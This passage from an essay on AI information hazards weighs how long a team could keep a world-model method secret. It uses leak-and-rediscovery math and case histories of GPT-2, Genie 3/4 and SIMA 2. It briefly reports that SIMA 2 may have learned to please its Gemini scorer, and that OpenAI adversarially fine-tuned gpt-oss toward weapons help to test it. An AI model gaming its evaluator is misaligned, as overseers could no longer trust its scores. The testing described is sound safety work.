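Conjecture's demand for unanimous consent addresses a problem that Bostrom and the philosophers Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named the *unilateralist's curse* in a 2016 paper. Suppose several people have the same idea, each can release it alone, and all want what is best for the world. Each estimates, with some error, whether release would do more good than harm. Since one person is enough to release the idea, the most optimistic of them decides for everyone. Something similar happens at auctions, where the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the item's worth.

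To see how fast the problem grows, say that releasing an idea would do one unit of net harm, and that each person's estimate is off by a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of one unit. A single person has a 16 per cent chance of mistaking the harm for a benefit. Among five people, the chance that at least one makes this mistake is

1 − 0.84⁵ ≈ 0.58,

and among ten it is 0.82. Nobody has to be careless or selfish for this to happen. Joliot-Curie's group put the others in this position in 1939 when it published its neutron measurements. So even if Ruthenis chooses only people who understand the risk, each further person adds another chance of an honest misjudgement.

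If the five people instead decide by majority vote, the chance of a harmful release drops to about 3 per cent. Under Conjecture's unanimity rule, it is about one in 10,000. Real colleagues would do worse, because they talk to each other and tend to make the same mistakes.

Requiring unanimity also blocks releases that would do good. If the idea would bring one unit of net benefit, there is a 58 per cent chance that at least one of the five will object. A team guarding a method for building powerful world models can probably accept this. A group like MIRI would lose much more, because its safety results are useless until other developers have them.

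These rules bind only the people who accept them. Someone who has the same idea independently doesn't take part in the vote and may not know about it.

### How long a secret lasts

Conjecture justified its lists with a calculation. If each of 30 people has a 99 per cent chance of keeping all the company's secrets, the chance that all 30 do is 74 per cent. At 95 per cent each it is 21 per cent, and at 90 per cent only 4 per cent. Conjecture concluded that secrets known to the whole company would leak. That conclusion is too pessimistic if the 99 per cent figure is right, since the secrets would then probably be kept.

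The calculation leaves out time and independent rediscovery. Let n be the number of people who know a secret, p the chance that any one of them leaks it in a given year, and λ the average number of independent rediscoveries per year. The chance that the group still has the secret to itself after T years is then

S(T) = (1 − p)^(nT) · e^(−λT).

The first factor is the chance that nobody leaks, and the second is the chance that nobody else finds the idea. Take n = 10, p = 0.02 and λ = 0.2, which means one rediscovery every five years on average. I made up these inputs, and nobody knows the real ones. After one year S is 0.82 × 0.82, or about 0.67. After five years it is 0.36 × 0.37, or about 0.13. If the safety work takes two years, as in the opening section's example, the chance that the secret lasts long enough is 0.45, counting only the time after the model is finished.

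If the project hires 30 engineers who all learn the secret and are as reliable as the original ten, the chance of keeping it for a year drops from 0.67 to 0.36. Conjecture's lists help because they keep the number of people who know a secret below the number of employees.

We can't determine p from MIRI's experience. Suppose, again for illustration, that twenty people kept its research private for three years. If p were 0.02, they would manage this about 30 per cent of the time, so their success would be unsurprising whether p was 0.02 or almost zero. Any estimate would also apply only to a secret that few people wanted.

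The formula also understates the group's risk. It treats leaks as independent of one another, but a quarrel about the group's direction could turn several members against the group at once. It also treats rediscovery as independent of what members say. Ruthenis warned in *Don't Share Information Exfohazardous on Others' AI-Risk Models* that someone who hears a secret may half-consciously drift into research that leads back to it, and then believe they found it alone. So λ may rise with the number of people told. Finally, the formula leaves out the group's own organisation and the state, either of which can end the head start without any leak or rediscovery.

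### Rediscovery by machines

AI systems that do research could raise λ a great deal, because outsiders would need less time to find the idea. Nobody knows how much less, but suppose half the work of rediscovering the idea consists of well-defined tasks, which AI systems do ten times faster, while people do the rest at the old pace. The whole job takes 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55 times as long, and λ rises from 0.2 to about 0.36. The human half keeps λ below 0.4 however fast the AI systems become. But if AI systems also choose what to investigate and the entire job goes ten times faster, λ rises to 2.

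| λ | Still secret after 1 year | After 2 years | After 5 years | Time until the chance falls to one half | The same if nobody ever leaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.67 | 0.45 | 0.13 | 21 months | 42 months |
| 0.36 | 0.57 | 0.32 | 0.06 | 15 months | 23 months |
| 2 | 0.11 | 0.01 | below 0.001 | 115 days | 127 days |

A group that never leaks doubles the time in the table's fifth column when λ is 0.2, but gains only twelve days when λ is 2. Vetting, lists and closed rooms all affect p and n, and they matter little once outsiders can find the idea within months.

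How much λ rises for Ruthenis's idea depends on whether anyone looks for it. AI companies will probably point most of their automated researchers at the methods they already use, and Ruthenis believes almost nobody works on his. But lower research costs also make it reasonable to follow up unlikely leads. His public posts set out the goal and divide it into subproblems, so they would make a good brief for an automated researcher assigned to it.

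The group can use the same tools. If its two years of safety work also shrink to a tenth, or about ten weeks, the chance that the secret lasts until the work is done is 0.64 even with λ at 2. This is higher than the original 0.45 because the members have less time to leak. But the group would need AI systems as good as its rivals', and the companies that build the best ones can use them internally before anyone else can buy them. Some of the safety work, such as human trials, would also speed up less.

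## GPT-2: a text predictor released in stages and later trained to act

OpenAI, a research company in San Francisco, had a working language model, GPT-2, in 2019 and released it in stages, whereas MIRI hid its ideas before anyone could use them. GPT-2 only predicts text. Given "the cat sat on the", it assigns a probability to every possible next word, and a program that picks a likely word and repeats the process can write whole articles. The staged release delayed outsiders by about half a year. Before the release was complete, OpenAI's own researchers had trained GPT-2 with reinforcement learning, and its successors now browse the web and write software.

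### The release in 2019

Shevlane's doctoral thesis, *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, which draws on 42 interviews, reconstructs how OpenAI released GPT-2. OpenAI had trained four sizes of the model, with 117 million, 345 million, 762 million and 1.5 billion parameters, on 40 gigabytes of internet text. On 14 February 2019 it described all four in a technical paper but released only the smallest, with part of the code. In May it said that it would release larger versions in stages, leaving time between releases to look for harm.

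OpenAI's announcement gave the danger of mass-produced fake news and abuse as the reason for releasing GPT-2 in stages. The people Shevlane interviewed gave other reasons. Colleagues who tried the model in 2018 had asked that nobody release it before the American midterm elections in November. Some staff expected far more dangerous models within a few years and wanted to set an example so that researchers would get used to caution first. Google researchers had also published a related network in January 2019 and listed "generating realistic, long articles" among its exciting uses. OpenAI's staff expected Google to say little about the risks and wanted to speak first.

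All of these reasons concern text that other people might generate. A release schedule doesn't limit what the developer does with the model in the meantime.

Several groups set out to build their own versions.

| 2019 | OpenAI releases | Others |
|---|---|---|
| February | 117 million | |
| May | 345 million | The University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI publish Grover, a similar model for fake news, but give the largest version only to researchers who ask |
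| June | | Connor Leahy announces a copy of the largest GPT-2, then decides not to publish it |
| August | 762 million | Two Brown University students publish a copy of the largest GPT-2 |
| September | | Salesforce publishes a model with 1.6 billion parameters, and the Grover team releases its largest |
| November | 1.5 billion | |

To reproduce GPT-2, a group needed code, data and computing power. OpenAI had supplied much of the code, the data came from public web pages, and Shevlane puts the computing at $25,000 to $50,000. Leahy, who later ran Conjecture, was then an undergraduate in Germany. He put in about 200 hours, and Google gave him computing worth about $43,000. OpenAI's head of policy, Jack Clark, called him and described how propagandists might use the model, but Leahy still leaned towards publishing. Then Buck Shlegeris of MIRI argued that GPT-2 itself would do little harm,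 and that what mattered was getting researchers into the habit of caution before dangerous systems arrived. Leahy changed his mind at once. (His copy also turned out to be worse than he had thought.)

The Brown students, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, used about $500,000 worth of free Google computing, much of it on variants no better than their first attempt. Gokaslan thought a patient person could do it for under $10,000. They published on 22 August, just over six months after OpenAI's announcement.

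### Why the delay depended on everyone else

Any one of these groups could end the delay for all of them, which is the unilateralist's curse again. Shevlane points out that AI research is also badly organised for collective restraint. Nearly 500 organisations contributed papers to one major conference in 2020. More than half of the papers came from universities, which have little power to stop researchers from publishing, and researchers' careers depend on publications. Progress also comes in small steps, so people disagree about which model is the first dangerous one. One researcher mocked OpenAI by pointing out that GPT-2 had beaten the previous best score on a test with Wikipedia text by only 0.8, and many others took its warning as a boast.

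Hardware suppliers had their own reasons to help people copy GPT-2. Google rents out processors it designed, and Gokaslan thought Google wanted papers about models that were easiest to train on them. Nvidia, which sells competing processors, published code for training even larger language models but did not release the weights of those it had trained. So even if a small team restrains its own researchers, a hardware company may still offer the team's rivals free computing.

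Companies held back more readily than universities did. The AI company Hugging Face waited for OpenAI before releasing larger models, and the Israeli company AI21 did the same even though it considered the danger exaggerated. Shevlane attributes this to companies reviewing papers before publication and employing people who worry about bad press. This is only partly reassuring for a world-model team, because fear of bad press may lead a company to withhold a fake-news generator but gives it no reason to refrain from training a useful agent.

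Shevlane calls the staged release a partial success and estimates that four to seven months passed before an attacker could download a model comparable to the largest GPT-2. It is hard to say what the delay prevented. When OpenAI released the last version in November, it reported that the feared disinformation had not yet appeared on public platforms.

The delay also made protective research harder. OpenAI gave the larger models to four outside research groups, which studied disinformation, extremist use, bias and ways to detect machine-written text. Most other researchers had to wait for the public releases. Rowan Zellers, who led the Grover project, thought this delay was the greater danger, because defenders need to study a model to prepare for it.

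### When publication helps the defence

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) trace Zellers's argument to computer security, where a researcher who finds a flaw in a program usually warns the maker before publishing it. Publication helps criminals, but it helps the maker and the users more, because a programmer can often write a patch within weeks and send it to every computer automatically.

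Other fields lack such a repair. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key and one of the building's locks, and the only complete remedy was to replace the locks. A blueprint for a uranium centrifuge does not help anyone defend against nuclear weapons. Misuse of AI often resembles these cases. When criminals faked a chief executive's voice on the telephone, they exploited people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which nobody can change quickly.

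Whether publication does more good than harm depends on several factors. The table compares a typical software flaw with a method for building powerful world models, where the fear is that people will use the method to train agents.

| Factor | Software flaw | World-model method |
|---|---|---|
| Would the people who might misuse it find it anyway? | Often, since flaws are common and fairly easy to find | Perhaps not for years, if Ruthenis is right that almost nobody is looking |
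| Could they apply it? | Yes, and with ready-made attack code even a beginner could | Only with data and computing power, which large AI companies have |
| Would defenders learn something they need? | Yes, the maker may not know about the flaw | Safety researchers would get a useful tool, but they already know the danger |
| Does an effective defence exist? | Usually a patch | No, because an agent learns from the same accurate forecasts that the safety work needs |
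| Would the defence spread? | Automatic updates carry it | Every capable developer would have to accept limits on training agents |

Judging by these factors, publication would favour the people the team worries about. This conclusion depends most on the first row, and Ruthenis's belief that few others are looking is hard to check. If a rival is about to publish the same method, secrecy protects little and deprives the team of outside help.

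Shevlane and Dafoe add that the people who gain most from a publication are those who can apply a result but could not have discovered it. They call this range of ability a *Goldilocks zone*. For a compression algorithm, the zone contains the big AI companies, which have many engineers and computers. For finished weights, it also includes groups that could not have paid for the training. Publishing "only the theory" therefore gives the advantage to the organisations most able to build a powerful agent.

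The framework is written in terms of attacks, which fits this case imperfectly, because a company that trains an agent in a stolen or rediscovered world model probably expects to do good with it. Shevlane and Dafoe cover such cases in an appendix on unintended harm, where the main defence is to make the technology safer, possibly before publication. For an agent trained in a world model, that would mean a working solution to alignment, which is one of the things Ruthenis wants the model to produce. The team could publish its method once the safety work had succeeded, because other developers would then have a defence to adopt.

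They also advise researchers to disregard the common excuse that someone else will publish soon, and to ask what decision the whole field ought to make. This is close to the argument that persuaded Leahy. It is good advice for deciding whether to publish, but a team estimating how long its head start will last has to account for everyone who may not follow it.

### Proposals for publishing more carefully

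While OpenAI was still releasing GPT-2, Ovadya and Whittlestone (2019), in *Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research*, objected to treating publication as all or nothing. They distinguished what a group releases, when, and to whom. A group can release a concept, code, data, weights or a running system. It can do so on a fixed date, after a periodic review, or when a particular event occurs, such as someone else publishing the same technique. It can give access to the public, to applicants it has checked, or to organisations that have passed an audit.

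For a world-model team, the event could be the completion of the safety work, or proof that a rival already has the method, because keeping it secret would then achieve little. Ovadya and Whittlestone also warn of an *access ratchet*, in which people learn of a technique, turn it into a convenient product and find it profitable, and each step is hard to reverse. A team therefore has the most control before anyone has a convenient tool for training agents in its model.

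They list four difficulties with any such scheme. There may be no clear line between dangerous and harmless research. A field's ordinary goal, such as convincing dialogue, may itself be dangerous because it can be used for propaganda. Groups that ignore an agreement gain an advantage over those that keep it. And two harmless results can become dangerous when combined, which is the commenter's worry about adding better prediction to reinforcement learning. The history of GPT-2 contains an example. In June 2017 Google researchers described the transformer, a network for translating text. In the same month researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind described a way to train an agent from human judgements of its behaviour, and demonstrated it on simulated robots and video games. Chatbots such as ChatGPT combine the two, though hardly any reviewer would have stopped either paper.

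A companion paper, *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research* (Whittlestone and Ovadya, 2019), traces much of the disagreement over publication to differing beliefs about how large the risks are, whether restriction works, and how soon stronger systems will arrive. It notes that restriction is also risky, because it leaves control of AI to a few rich groups. It lists five questions that publication norms must answer: what the release options are, when each applies, what process is used to choose among them, who takes part, and who manages and pays for it all. Ruthenis's plan answers part of the first question, since he will share sensitive ideas with specific people he trusts. The plan doesn't specify the process for choosing or who could overrule him.

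The Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include companies and universities, put forward a fuller set of norms in 2021. Partnership on AI's *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021) makes six recommendations:

- Researchers should report what their work adds, its likely consequences and the computing power it took.
- They should make discussion of consequences a normal part of research.
- Research leaders should review those consequences early, when an idea is still taking shape.
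- They should praise people who identify harms.
- Conferences and journals should judge how seriously a paper engages with its consequences.
- They should have a separate panel, with experts from several fields, decide what to do about risky papers.

Early review is the most useful of these for a small team, because a head start can begin to shrink with the first promising result. A separate panel could also veto decisions by the team's leaders, who lack the independence to check themselves, though each panel member is another person who might leak. Partnership on AI wants teams to report the computing power they used, partly because the figure indicates what an attacker would need, but a rival can also use it to plan a copy.

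The white paper acknowledges other weaknesses. Discussing misuse can guide people who want to cause harm, and researchers may play down dangers if they expect an honest account to get their paper rejected. Much AI research also reaches the public without passing through a journal. None of the six recommendations would have bound Leahy, who planned to upload a file from home.

### How OpenAI trained GPT-2 to please people

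A language model needs less conversion to become an agent than the world models in the section on Dreamer 4. Its next-word probabilities already work as a policy if a program treats each word as an action. Training that policy changes the predictor itself, whereas Dreamer 4's third phase does not change its world model.

In September 2019, Daniel Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI published *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. They used the version of GPT-2 with 762 million parameters (774 million by OpenAI's corrected count). GPT-2 wrote four continuations of a text, and a paid worker chose the best. A second network learned from these choices to predict how much people would like any continuation. Reinforcement learning then adjusted GPT-2 to score highly. For a text x and a continuation y, the full reward was

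R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β ln[π(y | x) / ρ(y | x)],

where r is the second network's score, π(y | x) is the probability that the new model gives the continuation, and ρ(y | x) is the probability that the original GPT-2 gave it. The last term does the same job as the KL term in Dreamer 4 and keeps the model close to ordinary language. If training makes a continuation four times as likely as before and β is 0.1, the penalty is 0.1 × ln 4, or about 0.14. For simple changes of style, such as a more cheerful tone, about 5,000 human choices were enough.

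In one accident, a programming error reversed the sign of both the score and the penalty used in training. The workers had been told to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so while the researchers slept, the model learned to write fluent English that was almost all sexually explicit.

The result was hardly an agent, since it wrote one continuation and stopped. But it had gone from predicting what people write to choosing words that earned a reward. This happened seven months after OpenAI announced GPT-2, before outsiders could download the largest version. The researchers did it for safety, because they wanted to learn how to teach machines what people value and needed a capable language model to practise on. A world-model team could easily end up in the same position, since some of the most informative safety experiments involve training an agent and seeing what it does.

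### From predictor to agent, step by step

| Date | Step | Who took it |
|---|---|---|
| June 2017 | The transformer, built for translation | Google |
| January 2019 | AlphaStar, a StarCraft II player with a transformer as one component, trained by imitation and then reinforcement learning | DeepMind |
| February 2019 | GPT-2 | OpenAI |
| September 2019 | GPT-2 trained on human preferences | OpenAI |
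| December 2021 | WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 that searches the web and follows links to answer questions | OpenAI |
| January 2022 | InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions | OpenAI |
| March 2023 | Auto-GPT, a program that prompts GPT-4 over and over to pursue a goal | Toran Bruce Richards, an independent developer |
| September 2024 | o1-preview, trained by reinforcement learning to reason before it answers | OpenAI |
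| January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1, a comparable reasoning model with open weights | DeepSeek, a Chinese company |
| January 2025 | Operator, which uses a web browser on a person's behalf | OpenAI |
| 2025–2026 | Agents that write software and operate computers for long stretches | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others |

OpenAI took most of the steps after GPT-2 without anyone stealing its files. By 2022 it also had customers, and InstructGPT's ability to follow instructions made the model much easier to sell. (The section on funding covers how OpenAI became a business.)

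The first conversions of text predictors into agents took little computing or money beyond what had gone into the predictor. By OpenAI's figures, training the largest InstructGPT took about 65 petaflop/s-days of computing, less than 2 per cent of the 3,640 used to train GPT-3. People preferred the answers of an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. DeepSeek has reported spending $294,000 on the training that turned its base model into R1, compared with roughly $6 million on the base model, though neither figure includes the failed experiments that came before. A modest agent still takes little to train once the predictor exists, but developers now use far more computing at this stage for the strongest ones. In July 2025, xAI presented a chart showing about as much computing for Grok 4's reinforcement learning as for its original training.

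Researchers also used transformers as world models in the narrower sense. *Reinforcement Learning Plus Transformers Equals Efficiency* describes a 2022 system in which a transformer learned to simulate video games. An agent trained on the simulated play beat the average human score in ten games.

### Whether it happened "basically instantly"

The commenter who questioned Ruthenis said that developers had applied the transformer to reinforcement learning and agents "basically instantly". AlphaStar came 19 months after the transformer paper, Ziegler's experiment came after 27 months, and WebGPT came after four and a half years. Agents that ordinary customers could give tasks to took more than seven years. In October 2019, DeepMind researchers reported that the standard transformer was hard to train with reinforcement learning and proposed a modified version that learned reliably.

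The claim looks stronger if we measure the time from when a capable predictor exists. OpenAI trained GPT-2 with reinforcement learning within seven months of announcing it. Richards released Auto-GPT 16 days after OpenAI launched GPT-4, using only a paid account, although his program often got stuck in loops and finished few tasks.

Much of the early delay came from problems that others have since solved. In 2017 nobody had a text predictor worth converting into an agent or had shown that human judgements could steer one. Hafner and colleagues have now published a method for training agents in a world model, so a team that finishes a powerful world model today should expect a delay closer to the weeks it took Auto-GPT to appear than to the years that followed the transformer.

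The example of o1-preview suggests that secrecy may not protect a training method for long. OpenAI did not publish how it trained the model and hid its full reasoning from customers, partly to keep competitors from copying it. DeepSeek released a comparable model, DeepSeek-R1, 130 days later and explained how it had trained it. Reinforcement learning alone raised an early version's score on a mathematics competition from 15.6 to 71.0 per cent. DeepSeek did have advantages that Ruthenis's rivals may lack. Many laboratories were already pursuing the same idea, and o1-preview proved that it worked. A world-model team could avoid giving rivals that proof by keeping its success quiet.

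### Staged release since 2025

Large laboratories have become less willing to publish the research itself. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had tightened its reviews and could hold back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months. One researcher there said they could not imagine the company publishing the transformer paper today. The reported motive was mostly commercial. Withholding papers probably also slows the spread of dangerous methods, but the company can still use those methods itself.

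In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language model since GPT-2. Its own researchers tried to misuse the model before release, rather than releasing it in stages as OpenAI had done in 2019. They used reinforcement learning to train it to help with biological threats and cyber-attacks, and the result was still weaker than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company rated below its "High" level of danger. This is a better test than releasing a smaller version and waiting to see what strangers do with it. A world-model team would find it hard to copy, because measuring how useful a world model is for training agents requires training an agent in it.

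OpenAI still provides its strongest models through the arrangement it introduced with GPT-3 in 2020, which Shevlane also studied. Customers use an account to send text to the model and receive its answers, without getting the model file. At first, OpenAI gave access only to applicants it had approved. This arrangement lets a developer give customers access in stages and refuse certain kinds of request.

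At each stage in 2019, OpenAI released model weights that it could never take back. When people use a model through an account instead, the weights stay on the developer's machines, so the developer can close the account or add a restriction later. But when the model is an agent, the developer can use these controls only to decide who may direct an agent it has already built. A team that wants no agent at all would need to limit its own work before one is built.

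Some researchers want common rules in place of each company's judgement. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) proposes tiers of openness based on how convincingly a developer has shown its model to be safe. Most models could stay open to everyone. Vetted researchers could download riskier ones, as they can with some medical data, and others could experiment in a *sandbox*, a closed environment where they can use a model without receiving its weights.

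Özcan and colleagues illustrate the lack of common rules with two releases from May 2025. Anthropic kept the weights of Claude Opus 4 private and warned that the model might help people make weapons of mass destruction, while DeepSeek published an updated R1 that scored higher on some general benchmarks. The comparison is rough because those benchmarks did not measure the danger Anthropic warned about. They also cite a 2024 estimate that open models trailed the best closed ones by 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. If one company publishes what another withholds, withholding it only delays public access until the first company catches up.

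In a sandbox, outside researchers could check a world model's predictions without getting a copy of the model, though their queries would still need limits. Özcan and colleagues accept that some future models may be too dangerous for any tier of open release. A general world model strong enough for Ruthenis's purposes would be a likely candidate, in which case his team would have to do most of the safety work itself.

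## Genie 3: a world model released in stages while its owner used it for agents

Google DeepMind's Genie 3 is closer than GPT-2 to what a small world-model team might build, because it predicts how a scene changes in response to actions. A user types a description or supplies a picture, and the model generates a place the user can move around in. It produces each frame from the earlier frames and the latest key press. Parker-Holder and Fruchter (2025) reported in *Genie 3* that the model runs at 24 frames per second, keeps a scene largely consistent for several minutes and remembers things that are out of view for up to a minute. It therefore works as a simulator for short periods.

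Google gave the public access to Genie in stages, as OpenAI had done with GPT-2, but did not release the weights. Meanwhile, its own researchers tested and trained agents in Genie's worlds.

### Two timelines

| Date | Access for outsiders | Work on agents at Google and Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | None. Google demonstrates Genie 2 but does not release it | The SIMA agent follows instructions in Genie 2's worlds |
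| August 2025 | Genie 3 goes to a small group of academics and creators | SIMA pursues goals in Genie 3's worlds |
| November 2025 | | SIMA 2 trains in Genie 3's worlds |
| January 2026 | Adult subscribers to Google's AI Ultra plan in the United States get Project Genie, a web app that runs Genie 3 for 60 seconds at a time | |
| February 2026 | | Waymo presents a driving simulator based on Genie 3 |
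| May 2026 | Subscribers worldwide get Project Genie, and can start from Street View images of American places | |
| October 2026 | Genie 4 goes to a small number of trusted testers | A Gemini model plans robot tasks that Genie 4 simulates |
| November 2026 | AI Ultra subscribers get Genie 4 | |

American subscribers had to wait 177 days after Google announced Genie 3. They then got a reduced version, which didn't let them change the weather or add a character while the world was running (Rivas, Breece and Chambers, 2026, *Project Genie*). Google announced the latest step on 18 November, 22 days after the first testers got Genie 4 (Rivas and Kumar, 2026, *Genie 4 is now available*). Google's stages are getting shorter, which leaves less time between them to look for harm.

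### The risks Google named

In August 2025 Parker-Holder and Fruchter wrote that Genie 3's open-ended, real-time worlds raised "new challenges for safety and responsibility", but did not specify any. They described the small preview as a way to collect feedback and learn about the risks. When Rivas and colleagues opened the app in January, they credited the testers with finding new uses for the model and mentioned no harm the testers had found. The shortcomings they listed all concerned quality: worlds that look wrong or break the laws of physics, characters that respond slowly, and the 60-second limit.

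Starling Lab is a Stanford and University of Southern California project on trustworthy digital records. Its *World Model News* (2026) describes giving Project Genie a 1930s photograph of migrant workers and walking around in the result. Nothing in the scene distinguished what the photograph showed from what the model had made up. Google has since dealt with part of this problem. According to NewsBricks' *Google DeepMind Unveils Genie 4 With Interactive Simulations*, Genie 4 has safeguards against harmful content and marks its output with SynthID, Google's hidden watermark.

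These risks, like the worries about GPT-2, concern what people might do with generated content. Google presented agent training as one of the main reasons to build the model and did not list it among the risks. Parker-Holder and Fruchter called world models a key stepping stone to artificial general intelligence because agents could train in an unlimited variety of simulations.

Google has a safety argument for training agents in world models. In *Genie 2*, Parker-Holder, Ball and colleagues (2024) described such models as a way to train agents safely while giving them broad enough experience. A robot that makes a mistake in simulation hurts nobody. But the argument covers accidents during training, whereas Ruthenis worries about what a capable agent does afterwards, and better training worlds make such an agent easier to build.

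### Agents from the start

Parker-Holder and colleagues introduced Genie 2 under a headline about training environments for "future general agents". They said a shortage of varied environments had held such agents back. As a demonstration, they used Genie 2 to generate a forest with two cabins, one with a red door and one with a blue door, and told SIMA, a DeepMind agent that follows written instructions in video games, to open each door. SIMA chose keyboard and mouse actions based on what was on the screen, and Genie 2 generated the frames.

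Parker-Holder and Fruchter repeated the demonstration with Genie 3 on the day they announced it. They pointed out that Genie 3 has no information about the agent's goal and only simulates what follows from the agent's actions. This is the same division of labour as in the heated room. In *Genie 3*, a talk at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference, Ball and Spencer again gave agent training as a main use.

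Seventeen of the 32 people who signed the Genie 2 announcement are also listed as SIMA 2 developers. The Genie 3 and SIMA teams thanked each other for access to the model and the agent.

Google never meant to keep Genie away from agents, so none of this is co-option, and we can't infer from it whether an organisation that wanted to abstain could. Each stage of the release restricted only people outside the company, and the head start was zero if we count Google's own agents. A small team that copied Google's release schedule would still need a separate rule for its own use of the model, and would probably need to keep the people who build agents off the team that builds the model.

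### What SIMA 2 learned in Genie's worlds

SIMA 2, which DeepMind announced in November 2025, is built around Gemini, Google's general-purpose language model. The SIMA Team (2025), in *SIMA 2*, trained a small version, Gemini Flash-Lite, on recordings of people playing games, with their key presses and written instructions. It then used reinforcement learning on tasks whose completion a program could check. Without this training, Flash-Lite completed 3.2 per cent of the game tasks and the larger Gemini Pro completed 7.0 per cent. SIMA 2 completed about twice as many as the first SIMA and came close to human players.

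All of that happened in ordinary games and research environments. The SIMA Team then placed the agent in photorealistic worlds from Genie 3, where it could already find its way to named objects. Next it let the agent practise there:

1. Gemini looks at the scene and proposes a task that seems achievable, such as finding a lollipop in a sweet shop.
2. SIMA 2 attempts the task, and Genie 3 generates what it sees.
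3. Another copy of Gemini watches the video and gives it a score from 0 to 100, where 50 or more counts as success.
4. The scored attempts become training data for the next version of the agent.

The agent practised only in cities and other urban settings, where its score rose on nearly every task, often by 25 points or more. The SIMA Team then tested it in natural landscapes it had not practised in, with tasks such as walking to a red mushroom, and it beat the original agent on most of them. The second result is more important because it suggests that the agent learned something general about finding its way and did not just memorise the places where it practised.

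Gemini did the scoring, so part of the gain may come from the agent learning what Gemini rewards. The SIMA Team had adjusted the scoring instructions to match human judgements, but only on a small set of videos. Most of the tasks involved only navigation, and the team calls the experiment preliminary. The team got stronger results from the same method in ASKA, a Viking survival game new to the agent. SIMA 2 at first succeeded on fewer than a quarter of a fixed set of tasks, but by the end it passed the threshold on all of them and had a higher average score than experienced human players. But ASKA is a real game with fixed rules, so an agent can't gain there by exploiting a world model's mistakes.

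The method also makes withholding rewards an even weaker safeguard, because a general-purpose model both generated the tasks and judged them, and outsiders can already download models that understand video.

DeepMind announced Genie 3, and 100 days later it announced that it had trained SIMA 2 there. Subscribers first got access to Project Genie 77 days after that. In the second announcement, *SIMA 2* (2025), Google DeepMind singled out the agent's ability to improve itself as a reason for care. It responded as it had with Genie 3, by offering early access to a small group of academics and game developers. That measure limits who may use the agent once the company has trained it.

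### Waymo's simulator

Waymo, the self-driving car company that shares a parent company with Google, trained Genie 3 further so that it generates lidar readings (distances measured with laser light) as well as camera images (Waymo, 2026). Engineers can specify what the car does, where other vehicles are and what the weather is like, and the resulting Waymo World Model generates what the car's sensors would record. They can also replay a real journey to see what would have happened if the car had not given way.

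Waymo says that most companies in its field train simulators only on recordings from their own cars. Because Genie 3 was trained on a very large and varied collection of videos, Waymo's version can generate events that its cars have never recorded, such as a tornado or an elephant on the road. Waymo's experience suggests that a developer with a general world model needs its own recordings mainly to adapt the model to its sensors. Scarce fleet recordings would then protect large companies less than the opening section implied, and the weights of a general model would be more valuable to a thief.

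Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Says Genie 3 Simulations Can Help Boost Robotaxi Rollout* (2026) reports that Waymo uses these worlds to train its driving software for rare situations. Waymo also describes them as a stricter safety test. Training and testing use the same simulator, which again makes it hard to permit one and forbid the other. Waymo gives no figures for how much the simulator has improved its driving, so the benefit to the agent remains Waymo's own claim.

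Waymo presented the simulator on 6 February 2026, eight days after American subscribers got Project Genie. Waymo must have started work well before that, with access that subscribers still don't have. Subscribers can't retrain the model or add a sensor, and Harper, in *Google DeepMind Launches Project Genie For AI-Generated Worlds, Try It Here*, found that they could steer only with a few keys.

Google's interest in agents has continued with each version. In *Simulate real-world places with Project Genie and Street View*, Rivas, Herbert and Segaran (2026) told subscribers that they could explore the Golden Gate Bridge as if it were under the sea, and added that AI agents and robots could use the same feature to practise dealing with the real world. The Free Press Journal's *Google DeepMind Unveils Genie 4 For Real-Time AI Worlds With Built-In Audio* describes an experiment in which a Gemini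 4 Argon model divided robot tasks into steps and Genie 4 simulated each step. This is closer to planning than to training a policy, and it needs only a language model and a simulator that can exchange instructions and pictures.

### Open models catch up

Google kept Genie 3's weights private, but within months other companies had released downloadable real-time world models. In December 2025, four and a half months after Google announced Genie 3, the Chinese company Tencent released HY-WorldPlay, part of its HY-World series, with open weights. It generates 24 frames per second, the same rate as Genie 3. Robbyant, a robotics company owned by Ant Group, released LingBot-World in late January 2026, at about the time Project Genie opened to Americans. Within days of Project Genie's launch, Starling Lab was pointing readers who did not want to pay Google to HY-WorldPlay and LingBot-World, which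 they could run on their own machines. Robbyant released LingBot-World 2.0 in July.

These models don't match Genie 3 in every respect. The first LingBot-World ran at 16 frames per second, and its developers acknowledged that its memory became unreliable over long runs, it accepted few kinds of action and it needed expensive processors. Frame rate is also a poor measure of a simulator's usefulness for agents, because a fast model can still drift or respond wrongly to actions.

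Even so, a somewhat worse model with open weights may be more useful to someone training agents than a better one behind a subscription. They can run it without session limits or monitoring, and they can retrain it for a new robot, the way Waymo retrained Genie 3 for its cars.

The delay of four and a half months is typical. In October 2025, the research organisation Epoch AI estimated that open-weight language models lag about three months behind the best closed ones on average. It compared models by a combined score on many tests, so the estimate doesn't directly measure the lag for simulators. But the delays for GPT-2, AlphaFold 3 and o1-preview were similar, at three to seven months.

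Somebody had already demonstrated each of these products. Rivals learn from a demonstration that the goal is achievable and roughly how good the result can be, and their engineers can use it to persuade managers to pay for the work. Google also published part of the method. Parker-Holder and colleagues explained in 2024 that Genie 2 compresses video frames, uses a large transformer to predict the next compressed frame from earlier ones and the player's action, and needs a simplified copy to run in real time. Several companies were working on similar systems anyway, and Tencent's engineers had probably begun before they saw Genie 3. So the four and a half months may show only how close together the competitors were, not how long copying took.

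Ruthenis's idea is in a different position if, as he believes, almost nobody is looking for it and nobody has shown that it works. The formula from the section on MIRI gives an idea of the difference. If rivals need 4.5 months on average, λ, the number of independent rediscoveries per year, is 12/4.5, or about 2.7. Even if no one on the team ever leaks, the chance of still being alone after two years is then

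e^(−2.7 × 2) ≈ 0.005,

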